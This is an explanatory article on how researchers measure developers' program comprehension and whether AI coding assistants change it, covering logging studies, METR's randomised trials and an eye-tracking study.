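# Does AI coding assistance reduce how much developers read and understand code?

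## How researchers measure whether developers read and understand code

Program comprehension means working out what a piece of software does, how it does it and why. Developers do this every working day. To repair a fault or add a feature, they must first find the relevant lines in the codebase (all of a project's source code, kept with its history of changes), work out what those lines do, and predict what else will change along with them. Until recently people wrote almost all of that code, but since the early 2020s AI coding assistants, which run on large language models, have written a growing share of it. Researchers have therefore begun to ask whether developers who use these tools read less of their code, whether they understand it less well, and whether the software gets worse.

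Researchers can't observe understanding directly, so they measure it indirectly by logging keystrokes, labeling screen recordings, tracking eye movements, giving quizzes and planting bugs for developers to find. Two of these methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same developer, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between studies.

### The mental model

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) follows the software researcher Wyrich in defining comprehension as the degree to which someone has inferred the meaning of the code, judged against the task they are pursuing. A developer needs very little comprehension to change the colour of a button in an online shop, but a lot to change how the shop charges a credit card.

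As developers read code, they build a mental model, an internal picture of the program's parts and how they affect one another that is good enough to predict what the program will do. Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants*, describe two ways of building it. Top-down readers start from the overall structure and work towards the details, and experienced developers tend to read this way because they recognise familiar patterns. Novices more often read bottom-up, working out the meaning line by line. Most people switch between the two, forming guesses about the code and confirming or dropping them. Levy and Feitelson, as summarised in *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), found that developers build their model of a large system slowly and in layers.

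Developers build a mental model of code as they write it. To write a loop, they have to decide what it runs over, when it stops and what happens if the list is empty, and they learn more about the code when they fix a failing test. Oertel and colleagues explain that developers checking their own code can therefore compare it with what they remember writing and why, while those checking unfamiliar code have to trace it step by step against a description of what it should do. Developers who prompted an AI for the code probably fall somewhere in between, since they wrote the request and judged the answer but constructed little or none of the code.

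### How much time comprehension took before AI

Papers long repeated, on thin and mostly anecdotal evidence, that comprehension takes half of a developer's time, so Minelli, Mocci and Lanza set out to measure it in *I Know What You Did Last Summer*. They installed a logger in Pharo, a code editor for the programming language Smalltalk, and recorded every keystroke, mouse movement and window change in 738 sessions from 18 volunteers, about 197 hours in total. They grouped events less than a second apart into bursts and counted longer gaps as understanding, up to five minutes, after which they treated the developer as absent. The one-second threshold comes from psychology, where it approximates the time a person needs to move from a physical action to the next thought. The researchers also counted time spent inspecting running programs and time spent moving the mouse without clicking, because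 screen videos showed that people often follow a line with the pointer as they read.

Understanding accounted for about 70% of recorded time, and pauses alone made up 65.5 of those 70 percentage points. Minelli and colleagues concede that a developer may pause for other reasons, such as to look at a phone. They expect these errors to be offset by time spent reading documentation outside the editor, which the logger missed. The sample is a more serious weakness, because one developer contributed 407 of the 738 sessions and three doctoral students contributed more than 85% of the hours.

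In *Measuring Program Comprehension*, Xia, Bao and colleagues criticised that sample and ran a much larger study with a similar method. They followed 78 professionals on seven projects at two Chinese outsourcing companies for two weeks, a total of 3,148 working hours. Their logger covered web browsers and document readers as well as code editors, and it filtered out news, shopping and games by keyword. They again counted a pause of between one second and five minutes as comprehension. To check the logger, they filmed the screens of two developers for four hours each and asked them to label their activities. The labels and the logger's figures differed by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

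| Share of recorded time | Minelli and colleagues | Xia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 69.9% | 57.6% |
| Navigation (browsing and searching) | 3.6% | 24.0% |
| Editing code | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Rearranging windows | 13.8% | no separate figure |
| Outside the editor | 7.9% | no separate figure |
| Other | none | 13.4% |

The 70% comprehension figure covers time in one editor, while the 58% figure covers most of what developers did at the computer, including reading tutorials and requirements documents. The 58% comes from the field study by Xia and colleagues, who say readers who regard navigation as part of comprehension can add it, raising the total to about 82%. Other measurements were lower. In an experiment by Ko and colleagues, ten participants spent around 35% of their time on understanding, and *Empirical Study of Phased Model of Software Change* (2019) reports a median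 of 50% over 34 changes, with wide variation between changes. The meaning of the figures also changes as people quote them. Qiao and colleagues give 52 to 70% as a share of the time that software maintenance takes, while *Faster but Not Wiser* gives the same range as a share of developers' time in general.

Editing took only about 5% of the time in both studies, but a tool that types for the developer may save more than that. The method counts pauses as comprehension, and developers use pauses to plan what to write next as well as to read existing code. If an AI tool does some of the planning, measured comprehension time could fall even if the developer reads as much as before. It could also rise without any more reading, because the one-second rule counts forty seconds spent waiting for an AI's answer as comprehension.

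### Autocomplete, chat assistants and coding agents

AI tools differ in how much code they write for the developer, and so in how much reading they make unavoidable. Autocomplete suggests the next lines as the developer types. The developer still decides what to write and where, and sees the AI's code a few lines at a time. Developers do go back over this code. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Sahoo and colleagues in which developers later deleted 18% of the suggestions they had accepted and heavily rewrote another 7%.

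A chat assistant answers questions and offers code in a separate conversation, often a whole function or file at once. Developers need some understanding to integrate that code into a project, because names and data types must match the existing code. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) studied 621 diary entries by 207 students on a software project in Sweden. One student said code from ChatGPT would be hard to integrate without understanding it, and others who lacked this basic understanding failed to integrate the code.

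Coding agents remove that step too, because they edit files and run commands themselves. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) contrasts older tools, which completed code or answered queries, with agents that navigate a codebase, plan several steps and carry them out with little supervision. The developer writes a prompt and reviews the outcome without having to open a file. The review may involve reading the diff, which shows the lines a change adds and removes, or running the program to see whether it works.

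Product names are a poor guide to how developers in a study used AI. GitHub Copilot, for example, began as autocomplete and now includes a chat assistant and an agent, so two studies of Copilot may have examined quite different ways of working.

### Measures of time and attention

Telemetry automatically logs what people do in a tool. It is cheap, does not interrupt anyone and can run for years; Sergeyuk and colleagues drew on two years of logs from 800 developers. But the logs record only actions, so analysts have to infer reading from the gaps between them. The logs also leave out any software the logger does not cover. Xia and colleagues excluded command-line tools, where the user types text commands, because developers at the two companies rarely used them on Windows. Many coding agents now run on the command line, so the same logger could miss most of a developer's work today.

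With labelled screen recordings, researchers watch a video of the screen and assign each stretch to a category, such as reading code, typing or waiting for the AI. This lets them separate waiting from reading, but it takes many hours of viewing and a good deal of judgement. Xia and colleagues rejected the method for their own main measurement because it relies on subjective interpretation and because nobody could label two weeks of work by 78 people. Researchers can check whether two labellers agree. When two members of that team sorted 200 long comprehension sessions by cause, their agreement reached 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. But even labellers who agree perfectly cannot tell from a motionless screen whether the developer is studying the code or thinking about something else.

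Eye tracking uses a camera to record which lines of code a developer looks at, for how long and in what order. These recordings do not show what the developer understood. A developer may spend a long time on a line because they are confused or careful, or move on quickly because they already understand it or are not interested.

*From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026) describes how comprehension research moved from self-reports and observation towards eye tracking and brain measurements. The brain measurements include functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, and electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp. These signals indicate mental effort, but effort is low both when a reader has mastered the code and when they have stopped trying, so researchers need another measure to interpret a low reading. Using a scanner also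 limits experiments to short snippets rather than the codebases that people work on.

Time and attention are therefore weak evidence of understanding. In the study by Xia and colleagues, senior developers spent a significantly smaller share of their time on comprehension than junior developers, and few people would say that they understood less. The team also examined 200 sessions with more than 20 minutes of comprehension and found missing or inadequate comments in 46% of them and meaningless names in 38%, so long reading times often reflected bad code. If an AI tool produces clearer names and fuller comments, reading time may fall with no loss of understanding. Time and attention can also overstate understanding, because a developer can scroll through every line of a change, approve it, and be unable to say afterwards what it does. Osmani (2026), in *Comprehension Debt*, makes this complaint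 about code review, where teams have long assumed that somebody who has reviewed code has also understood it.

### Measures of understanding

Qiao and colleagues call quizzes, which ask people for facts about a program, the most popular way to test comprehension. Quizzes are easy to mark, and everyone gets the same questions. But the score depends on what the researcher chose to ask and whether people can see the code while they answer. A quiz also tests memory if the code is hidden, and it may test little more than the ability to look something up if the code is visible.

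Another approach is to plant a mutation, a small bug in working code, and see whether the developer finds it. Oertel and colleagues used five kinds of change, including shifting a number by one, reversing a condition and swapping a plus for a minus. They avoided changes that would stop the program from compiling, because they wanted to test understanding of the logic rather than the language's syntax. Each participant searched for four mutations in every piece of code they had produced and five in a piece they had never seen, so that nobody could stop at an expected number. The researchers then divided the search time by the number of bugs found. The method works on any solution, whoever wrote it. But memory helps here too: participants attributed 59% of the bugs they found in their self-written code to remembering the original. Developers can also spot a local fault, such as a reversed condition,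 without knowing why the program is structured as it is or how the rest of the system depends on it.

Asking developers to extend or repair the code is the test most like their actual work. *Faster but Not Wiser* notes that changing a program successfully has traditionally depended on an accurate mental model of the relevant code. AI weakens that link. If participants may use an assistant, the result partly measures the assistant's ability. If assistants are banned, it partly measures how well participants program without one, which some may no longer practise much.

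Researchers can also have developers explain the code, in writing or aloud. Explanations can reveal developers' reasoning, which bug hunts and most quizzes cannot. But people who talk well tend to score higher, and someone has to grade the explanations. Talking also changes how developers work, a criticism Xia and colleagues made of an earlier field study in which 28 developers commented on what they were doing while researchers watched. This is a bigger concern in research on AI, since a developer who must explain generated code may study it far more closely than usual.

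The easiest measure is to ask developers to rate their own understanding, usually from 1 to 5. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, each extra point was associated with about 20% less time per bug. Yet 18 of 33 participants gave the same score to code they had written and code they had generated, although the group as a whole did better on code they had written. People are also poor at reporting their own habits. Sergeyuk and colleagues surveyed 62 AI users, who reported gains in productivity and little change in anything else, while the logs of other developers who used AI showed changes well beyond productivity.

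### One function, five tests

An example shows how much the results of these tests can differ. The Python function below calculates what a library charges for a late book.

```python
def late_fee(days_late, is_member):
    grace = 3
    if is_member:
        grace = 7
    if days_late <= grace:
        return 0
    fee = (days_late - grace) * 0.50
    if fee > 20:
        fee = 20
    return fee
```

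Non-members have three free days and members seven. After that the fee grows by 50 cents a day until it reaches 20.

To test recall, researchers might hide the code and ask how many free days a member gets. A developer who typed the number 7 into the function an hour ago will probably know, while one who pasted the function may not, even though they may understand it perfectly well when they look at it again.

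A purpose question asks why the function compares the fee with 20. The code shows that this line sets a maximum, but not the reason for it, which may be that a forgotten book should never cost more than a new copy. A developer who used AI may answer as well as one who wrote the function by hand if the prompt included the maximum. If the prompt asked only for a late fee and the AI added the maximum, the developer may not know it exists.

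The next question is about a changed line. If the seventh line multiplied all the late days by 0.50 without first subtracting the free ones, what would a non-member pay for a book that is five days late? The answer is 2.50, whereas the original function gives 1.00. A competent programmer who has never seen the function can do the arithmetic in half a minute with the code on the screen, but answering without the code requires a mental model of how it works.

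For a mutation, an experimenter could change "greater than" in the eighth line to "less than". A non-member who is four days late would then owe 20.00 instead of 0.50, and very large fees would no longer be capped. Changing "less than or equal to" in the fifth line to "less than" would be a poor choice because it would not change any fee. On the last free day, the function would multiply zero days by 0.50 and still charge nothing. Developers who correctly saw no fault would lose a point.

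The extension task could be to double the fee for reference books while keeping the maximum of 20. The new code belongs between lines seven and eight. If a developer adds it just before the end, the function runs and passes a casual test with a book one week late, but it sometimes charges 40. A developer who gives the task to an agent may complete it correctly without learning anything about the function.

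### Study designs

The design of a study determines what a test score can show about AI. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign AI to people or tasks, so that on average the tool is the only systematic difference between conditions. A between-subjects trial compares different people under each condition. It is simple to run, but programmers vary so much in skill that a small trial can easily miss a real effect. A crossover trial compares the same people under every condition, but they need a different task each time, and the tasks may not be equally hard. Oertel and colleagues had each of 35 participants write one program alone, produce another with a chat assistant and only read the description of a third. They varied the order and which task went with which condition. They didn't mention the comprehension test until the programming was over, in case participants studied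 their code more than they normally would. Observational studies, such as comparisons of logs from AI users and non-users, capture real work over long periods, but the developers chose whether to use AI, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

### Comprehension debt

Developers fear these measurements will find "comprehension debt", the gap between how well people understand their software and how well their work requires them to. The term builds on "technical debt", a metaphor Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992 for the extra work that shipping immature code creates later. Ahmad credits "comprehension debt" to the software trainer Jason Gorman, who applied it to teams that produce code faster than they can understand it. The term was in use by November 2025, when jduncan (2025) quoted Gorman's definition in a blog post.

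The term "cognitive debt" has a separate origin, in an EEG study by Kosmyna and colleagues of 54 people writing essays. Those who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and the term referred to mental engagement rather than software development. The computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey did much to establish it among programmers. In a February 2026 blog post, Storey (2026) drew on the computer scientist Peter Naur's older idea that a program is more than its source code: it is a theory in its developers' minds about what the program does and how it can change. She described a student team that, by week seven or eight of a course, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but the deeper problem was that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions. A month later, *From Technical Debt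 to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) separated three problems: technical debt in the code, cognitive debt in a team's shared understanding, and intent debt when nobody has written down the goals and reasons. The library's unexplained maximum of 20 would be a small case of intent debt.

Osmani treats "comprehension debt" and "cognitive debt" as synonyms. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026), a review of 76 blog posts and similar sources, notes that recent research tends to use "comprehension debt" for individuals and "cognitive debt" for groups, but Ahmad applies "comprehension debt" to whole teams. The definitions also differ in ways that affect measurement. Osmani compares the amount of code that exists with the amount that anyone understands, so every unread line adds to the debt. Tavantzis and colleagues compare what people understand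 with what their present or future work requires them to understand. A throwaway script that nobody reads again creates no debt under their definition, and researchers have to specify a task before they can measure the debt.

Their version is more useful, and it fits the history of the problem. As the same review points out, developers have always relied on libraries and pasted snippets they did not fully understand; AI changes the speed and scale. Heavy use of AI does not have to produce a large debt. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) argues that someone can delegate a lot and build up little debt by checking and explaining the results, while a single opaque but critical component can create a high debt. Ahmad stresses that the debt is hard to see until someone has to change the code, which may be clean and pass every test. Storey's later *Cognitive Tours* (2026) describes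 a team in this state as one where nobody can confidently explain how the system works or predict what a change will do. Researchers can test both abilities by asking developers to explain the system and to answer "what if" questions about it.

For a long time, researchers rarely tested how well people understood code they had produced themselves. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich et al., 2022) catalogued 95 experiments, and Oertel and colleagues found that none of them measured how well participants understood their own code. Computing teachers had questioned students about their own programs, and a few researchers had studied how developers' familiarity with their systems fades. Otherwise, experiments used code that someone else had written, presumably because researchers assumed that people understood their own work.

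## Screen recordings of open-source developers working with and without AI

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, collected screen recordings during a randomised controlled trial in the first half of 2025 and had people label them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster. The recordings show how the developers spent their time within those tasks.

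### The trial

The 16 participants regularly contributed to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the codebases averaged 1.1 million lines. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split the big ones into pieces of two hours or less. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. Then a simulated coin flip decided, for each one, whether they could use AI. Because developers listed their tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't choose bigger or easier ones to suit the tool.

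Developers could use AI on 136 of the 246 tasks, chosen at random, but not on the other 110. The ban covered AI autocomplete, chat assistants and agents, but not search engines. On the 136 tasks that allowed AI, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat assistant and agent, and ran Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They used the agent on 55% of these tasks and the chat on 48%. After finishing each task, developers submitted a pull request and reported how long they had worked, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

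Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated a 20% cut. Becker and colleagues instead found that AI slowed them down, by 24% using reported times and by 25% using the length of the recordings on the same tasks, so poor timekeeping does not explain the error. A developer can time every task correctly and still misjudge the effect of AI, because they never see the same task done both ways.

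Comparing the raw averages gives a larger slowdown of 34%. The AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, since developers had forecast that they would take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 minutes for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

log(time) = a + b × AI + d × log(forecast without AI) + error

Here the variable AI is 1 for tasks that allowed AI and 0 for the rest. For two tasks with the same forecast, the time with AI divided by the time without it is e to the power b, which is estimated at 1.19. The 19% is therefore the better estimate of how AI changed the time a given task took, while the 34% is how much longer the tasks that allowed AI took.

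### What the labellers counted as reading

METR hired people who could program and knew Cursor to label 128 recordings, which contained 143 hours of video and covered about 29% of the time the developers worked. They marked what the developer was doing in steps of about ten seconds. The analysis used 27 specific activities grouped into eight categories: writing code, testing and debugging, reading or searching for information, tracking code changes with Git and environment work, prompting an AI, waiting for it, reviewing its output, and idling or doing something else.

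The researchers then dropped tasks on which a developer had used AI despite the ban, recordings that were broken for more than a tenth of their length, and recordings whose length differed by more than 20% from the time the developer had reported. That left 74 recordings totaling 84 hours, and 44 of the recordings came from tasks that allowed AI.

Developers switch constantly between reading and typing, so labellers marked a stretch as writing if the developer typed for more than half of it, and marked reading separately only if it lasted more than about 30 seconds. "Writing code" therefore includes a good deal of brief reading. Reading code that the AI had just generated and cleaning up that code each had their own label, so neither counts towards the reading total.

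Labellers could also mark a developer as "thinking" if the developer seemed to be at the computer working out what to do next. The instructions list this label beside "paused" and "unrelated". If the broad activity categories kept that grouping, silent thought about the code was counted as idle time. Minelli et al. and Xia et al. instead counted pauses of up to five minutes as comprehension, so the same pause could count as comprehension in their studies and as idle time in METR's.

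### Shares of time and minutes

When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and a smaller share reading and searching. They spent about 4% of their time waiting for the AI and 9% reviewing and cleaning up its output. They also spent time writing prompts and were idle for a somewhat larger share of the time.

A smaller share of a longer task can be the same number of minutes. Suppose that reading takes up 20% of a task without AI and 15% with it (both shares are invented for illustration). Going by the raw averages, a task that lasts 100 minutes without AI lasts 134 minutes with it. The developer reads for 20 minutes in the first case and for 15% of 134 minutes, or 20.1 minutes, in the second. The share has fallen by a quarter and the reading time has not changed. In general:

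minutes with AI ÷ minutes without AI = 1.34 × (share with AI ÷ share without AI)

An activity whose share of the time stays the same takes 34% more minutes, so its share has to fall by more than about a quarter before the developer saves any time on it. With the adjusted figure of 19% instead of the raw 34%, the share has to fall by more than about 16%, and the developer in the invented example saves two minutes.

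Newman (2025) allowed for this difference when interpreting METR's data in *Not So Fast*. Newman co-founded Google Docs and received feedback on the article from Becker and Rush. The table shows the published shares alongside Newman's account of the minutes.

| Activity | Share of time with AI (Becker and colleagues) | Minutes with AI (Newman) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Lower | Moderately lower |
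| Reading or searching | Lower | Moderately lower |
| Testing and debugging | Lower, if the minutes are equal | About the same |
| Git and environment work | Lower, if the minutes are equal | About the same |
| Prompting the AI | New activity | Extra time |
| Waiting for the AI | About 4% | Extra time |
| Reviewing and cleaning AI output | About 9% | Extra time |
| Idling and other | Somewhat higher | Considerably higher |

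The savings on writing and research were smaller than the time added by prompting, waiting and reviewing. But the 74 recordings are not a fair sample of the trial, because METR labelled short recordings first and developers often didn't record small changes they made after a review. The analysed recordings average 68 minutes, while the trial's tasks averaged two hours. Newman notes that many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing. The right multiplier for these recordings is therefore probably below 1.34, and they may understate the time developers lost when work with the AI went badly.

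The developers seem to have spent less time reading and searching when they used AI, but they may not have read less code. That category includes documentation and task descriptions, and an AI can shorten the search for a piece of code without shortening the reading. One participant said that Cursor had found a helper function they "didn't even know existed". Developers also read code when they review AI output, and 75% said they read every line of the AI code they used, though people who delegate more to agents may not. Reviewing and editing AI output took 9% of their time, or about eleven minutes of a two-hour task, so the total time spent reading code could have risen or fallen.

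The researchers also did not test what the developers understood. One developer said that when using AI he "didn't really think about some of the problems", while another noticed no difference in effort. We can't tell from the recordings which of them was typical.

The extra idle time is hard to interpret too. Newman suggests that people lose concentration while they wait for an AI. One participant admitted to using Twitter while waiting, and a labeller could plausibly label that time as "waiting" or "unrelated". The 4% for waiting may therefore understate the effect of the delays.

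Git and environment work, which covers saving changes, preparing pull requests and maintaining the tools on the developer's machine, took about as long with AI as without it. Cursor's agent could run commands, so it could have done some of this work. But regular contributors presumably had a working setup before the trial began, so AI had little time to save. Someone new to a project may spend far longer installing packages and getting the code to run, and these recordings provide little evidence about newcomers.

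### Why the result describes its setting and date

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers expected too much of AI and may have overused it. They knew their code very well. The codebases were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that the developers relied on. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and often spent time reviewing and testing the ones they rejected.

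The two explanations about knowledge matter most for program comprehension. After five years on a project, these developers already had the mental model that a newcomer has to build by reading. One said the AI lacked the context that a certain odd line had to stay for backwards compatibility, and that such things were very hard to explain to it. Developers slowed down more on the kinds of task they rated themselves expert in. The researchers warn against reading too much into such comparisons, because each splits a small sample, but the pattern fits what participants reported. AI helped one of them write a kind of test they had never written before, and another said no agent could beat the dedicated maintainer of a specialised part of the code.

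Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the same tools could therefore have saved a lot of time for people working in unfamiliar or new codebases. Those people would probably also have divided their time differently, since they would have had more to read.

The date also limits the result. The developers completed most of the tasks in February and March 2025, and Newman notes that none of them had adopted the agents Claude Code or OpenAI Codex, which were then very new. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes the finding as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting. A participant warned in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that anyone still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake.

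### The February 2026 update

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see what newer tools had changed. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 codebases. The new developers worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, concluded that the trial's data were an unreliable guide to AI's current effect. METR (2026) still published the raw estimates, in which a minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI.

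| Developers | Period | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original 16 | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so they do not establish a speed-up on their own. METR still thinks that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, and that the new estimates probably understate the gain because the people and tasks AI helps most were dropping out of the trial.

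A growing share of developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. Some developers also didn't finish the tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

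Developers' choices about which tasks to submit can hide a large effect. If AI cut the time for half of a developer's tasks by 80% and didn't change the time for the other half, and the developer submitted only the second half, the trial would show no effect. The first trial had a milder version of this problem, since the participant who warned against citing that trial later had also held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

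Agents also made it difficult to say how long a task took. Developers told METR that they often did unrelated work while an agent was running. Suppose a developer spends 5 minutes writing a prompt, leaves the agent to work for 40 minutes, and spends 10 minutes reviewing the result. The task takes 55 minutes in total, but only 15 minutes of the developer's attention. If it would have taken 45 minutes by hand, AI increased the total time by 22% but cut the developer's working time by two thirds.

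Activity labels have the same problem. A developer who reads the code for one task while an agent writes the code for another is both reading and waiting, so giving each stretch of video a single label leaves one of those activities out. The update reports only total times, so the 2025 recordings remain METR's evidence on how its participants divided their work.

### What Claude Code transcripts can and cannot measure

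Because developers no longer wanted to work without AI, a researcher at METR tried to estimate time savings from the transcripts that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, automatically keeps. These record what the user asked for and what the agent did. The researcher collected 5,305 transcripts that seven METR staff generated in January 2026. For each person and day, the researcher divided the time the work would have taken without AI by the time the person spent on it with AI. The results ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

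Both times were estimates. For the time with AI, the researcher counted every ten-minute window in which the person had typed at least one message, and counted it once even if they were talking to several agents. For the time without AI, one language model summarised the transcript and another estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the successful parts of the result. In a test of only 34 cases, the model's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of human estimates.

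The researcher regards the factors as a soft upper bound on the real gain, partly because a transcript exists only if somebody chose to use the agent. The transcripts leave out tasks that people did by hand because they expected AI to fail, as well as meetings and other work. If someone spends four hours on work that AI makes four times faster and four hours in meetings, they do 20 hours' worth of work in eight, a gain of 2.5 times rather than 4.

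People also use AI for work they would otherwise skip. In one person's sample of eight pull requests, 3.5 were work they would not have done without AI, and these accounted for about 47% of the estimated time. If AI writes an optional tool that would have taken a day to write by hand, that counts as a day saved, even if nobody would have spent that day on it. For this reason, when METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, it tried to measure how much more value they created with AI rather than how much faster they worked.

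The estimates of time without AI were also probably too high. The model estimated how long a generic experienced engineer would take, but staff tend to do the work they specialise in and would have finished sooner. It tended to count a session as successful if the user quit without complaining, and it could not detect when a later session had undone or repeated the work. When the researcher asked several colleagues to estimate their own time savings over a few days, every answer was lower than the figure from the transcripts.

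The rules for counting time also leave out some of the time developers spend reading. If a developer types a message, studies the agent's code for 25 minutes and then types another, at least one ten-minute window in between contains no message and is not counted. Long, careful reading therefore makes the AI look faster. A single short message counts as ten minutes, however, so the method can overcount the time of someone who types briefly and leaves. The model that estimated the time without AI also had instructions to ignore requests to explain code written in the same session, because an engineer who had written that code would not need the explanation. The time the person spends asking still counts towards the time with AI. In this one respect, the method counts against the AI the time developers spend seeking an understanding they would otherwise have gained by writing the code.

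The staff member with the highest savings factor, 11.6, ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the one with the lowest, 2.1, ran 1.05. The staff member with the highest factor often kept more than ten terminal windows open, wrote detailed plans, and let agents run for an hour or more at a time. Seven people are too few to tell whether running several agents caused the larger savings or whether the differences came from the people and their work. The extra tasks may also have been less valuable.

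By November 2026, METR was testing a design that doesn't ask anyone to give up AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned one of two Claude models and given eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone works on the same task, participants can't withhold tasks, and limiting active time avoids some of the problems with measuring time. But everyone in the pilot used AI, so the pilot can't show how their work would have differed without AI.

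## Eye tracking: installing packages compared with interpreting code

Unlike a screen recording, an eye tracker can show which open window a developer is looking at. A graduate team at the University of California, Berkeley used one to watch student developers in code editors with built-in AI. The students looked at the AI chat a good deal during routine work such as installing packages, but almost never while working out what a piece of code meant.

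### The Berkeley study

*How customization supports developer engagement* (Fraser, Deng and Thai, 2025) summarised the study for DORA, Google's research group on software delivery. The participants wrote Python and had one to five years of experience. They did two short tasks. One involved an unfamiliar library (ready-made code that a program can call on), and in the other they had to interpret a cryptic function. The researchers also interviewed them.

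Participants gave the AI chat nearly 19% of their visual attention during mechanical work, such as installing packages and writing boilerplate (standard code that takes little thought), but less than 1% during interpretive work. They often worked by hand to keep control and understand what they were doing, and ignored accurate suggestions that would have saved time.

The summary is about a page long. Fraser and colleagues don't report how many people took part, which editor or eye tracker they used, or how they decided that a glance had landed on the chat. Harlan and Fadden (2026) repeat the figures in *The new AI literacy*, a Google blog post, without adding these details. Readers therefore can't calculate a margin of error or tell whether one or two students account for most of the gap.

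Eye-tracking researchers usually divide the screen into "areas of interest", such as the code, the terminal and the chat, and add up how long the eyes rest on each. *That's Not the Feedback I Need!* (2025), a study of students using an AI tutor, used this method with tracking glasses. If the Berkeley team did the same, their result depends on how they drew the areas. An autocomplete suggestion appears inside the code, so a developer reading one might be counted as looking at code. The under-1% figure covers the AI chat, but Harlan and Fadden describe it as attention to AI in general.

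### What the gaze figures can support

In a hypothetical ten-minute task, 19% of a developer's attention would be just under two minutes and 1% would be six seconds. Six seconds is about enough to read a sentence, so the students barely looked at the chat when they interpreted code. The two minutes are harder to interpret because they could include typing a prompt, waiting for the answer and reading it.

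Neither figure measures time saved, and Fraser and colleagues report no baseline group that worked without AI. A developer who looks at the chat for two minutes may get a package working that would otherwise have taken twenty, or may get a command that fails and takes twenty minutes to fix.

The tasks also differed in where the answers were, which may partly explain the gap. Someone interpreting a function already has most of the evidence on the screen, while someone using an unfamiliar library has to look for information in a chat or in the documentation. The students may also have felt that asking an AI to interpret the function would defeat the purpose of the exercise. In a separate Berkeley project that Harlan and Fadden describe, students interviewed about their coursework called AI a tutor or teacher, and one said they ask it "what a piece of code is doing", a kind of help the eye-tracking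 participants hardly used.

The summary reports no comprehension test, so it is also unclear whether the students who ignored the chat understood the function better. Someone can ignore an accurate explanation and then misread the code. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign students to work with or without the chat, then test everyone on the function.

Harlan and Fadden claim more than this evidence supports when they write that AI creates cognitive load in such work and that "experienced developers know when to turn it off". The participants were students, and the published summary includes no comparison by experience and no measure of cognitive load. Fraser and colleagues sensibly advise developers to customise their tools, for example by showing suggestions only on demand, but they report no test of this advice.

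Other studies have recorded both where developers look and what they do. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024) used a tool called CodeGRITS to record eye movements and editor actions at the same time. *An Eye for AI* (2026) recorded the gaze, edits and responses to AI suggestions of 35 professionals and students. Researchers can use these combined records to see whether a developer read a suggestion before accepting it, which they can't tell from a percentage of attention.

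### Environment setup

Installing packages is one part of environment setup, the work of getting a project to run on a particular machine. According to *EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025), setup usually involves installing dependencies (the outside packages a project needs), but may also involve installing system software or setting configuration values.

Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *RAT*, built an AI agent for this job and published the steps it took on a Python project called aleapp. The agent looked through the folders, read the README file and the list of required packages, and installed those packages. It then tried to start the program, checked its Python version and switched to version 3.10, which wiped the earlier installation, so it installed everything again. It added one more package, ran some further checks and stopped at step 27. Running the commands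 took less than two minutes in total.

A person doing the setup would read the same files and error messages, and would probably learn which version of Python the project needs and where the program starts. A developer who delegates setup to an agent may miss this small amount of program comprehension. No study here tested whether that matters later.

Setup can also take people much longer than two minutes. Eliseeva and colleagues cite a study by Storks and colleagues in which people trying to reproduce language-processing research found setup the hardest part and sometimes spent several hours on it. They also cite a survey by Aghajani and colleagues in which 68% of developers considered incomplete documentation of installation, deployment and release a significant issue. Both findings come from people's own reports rather than measured times.

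### Why experiments rarely time it

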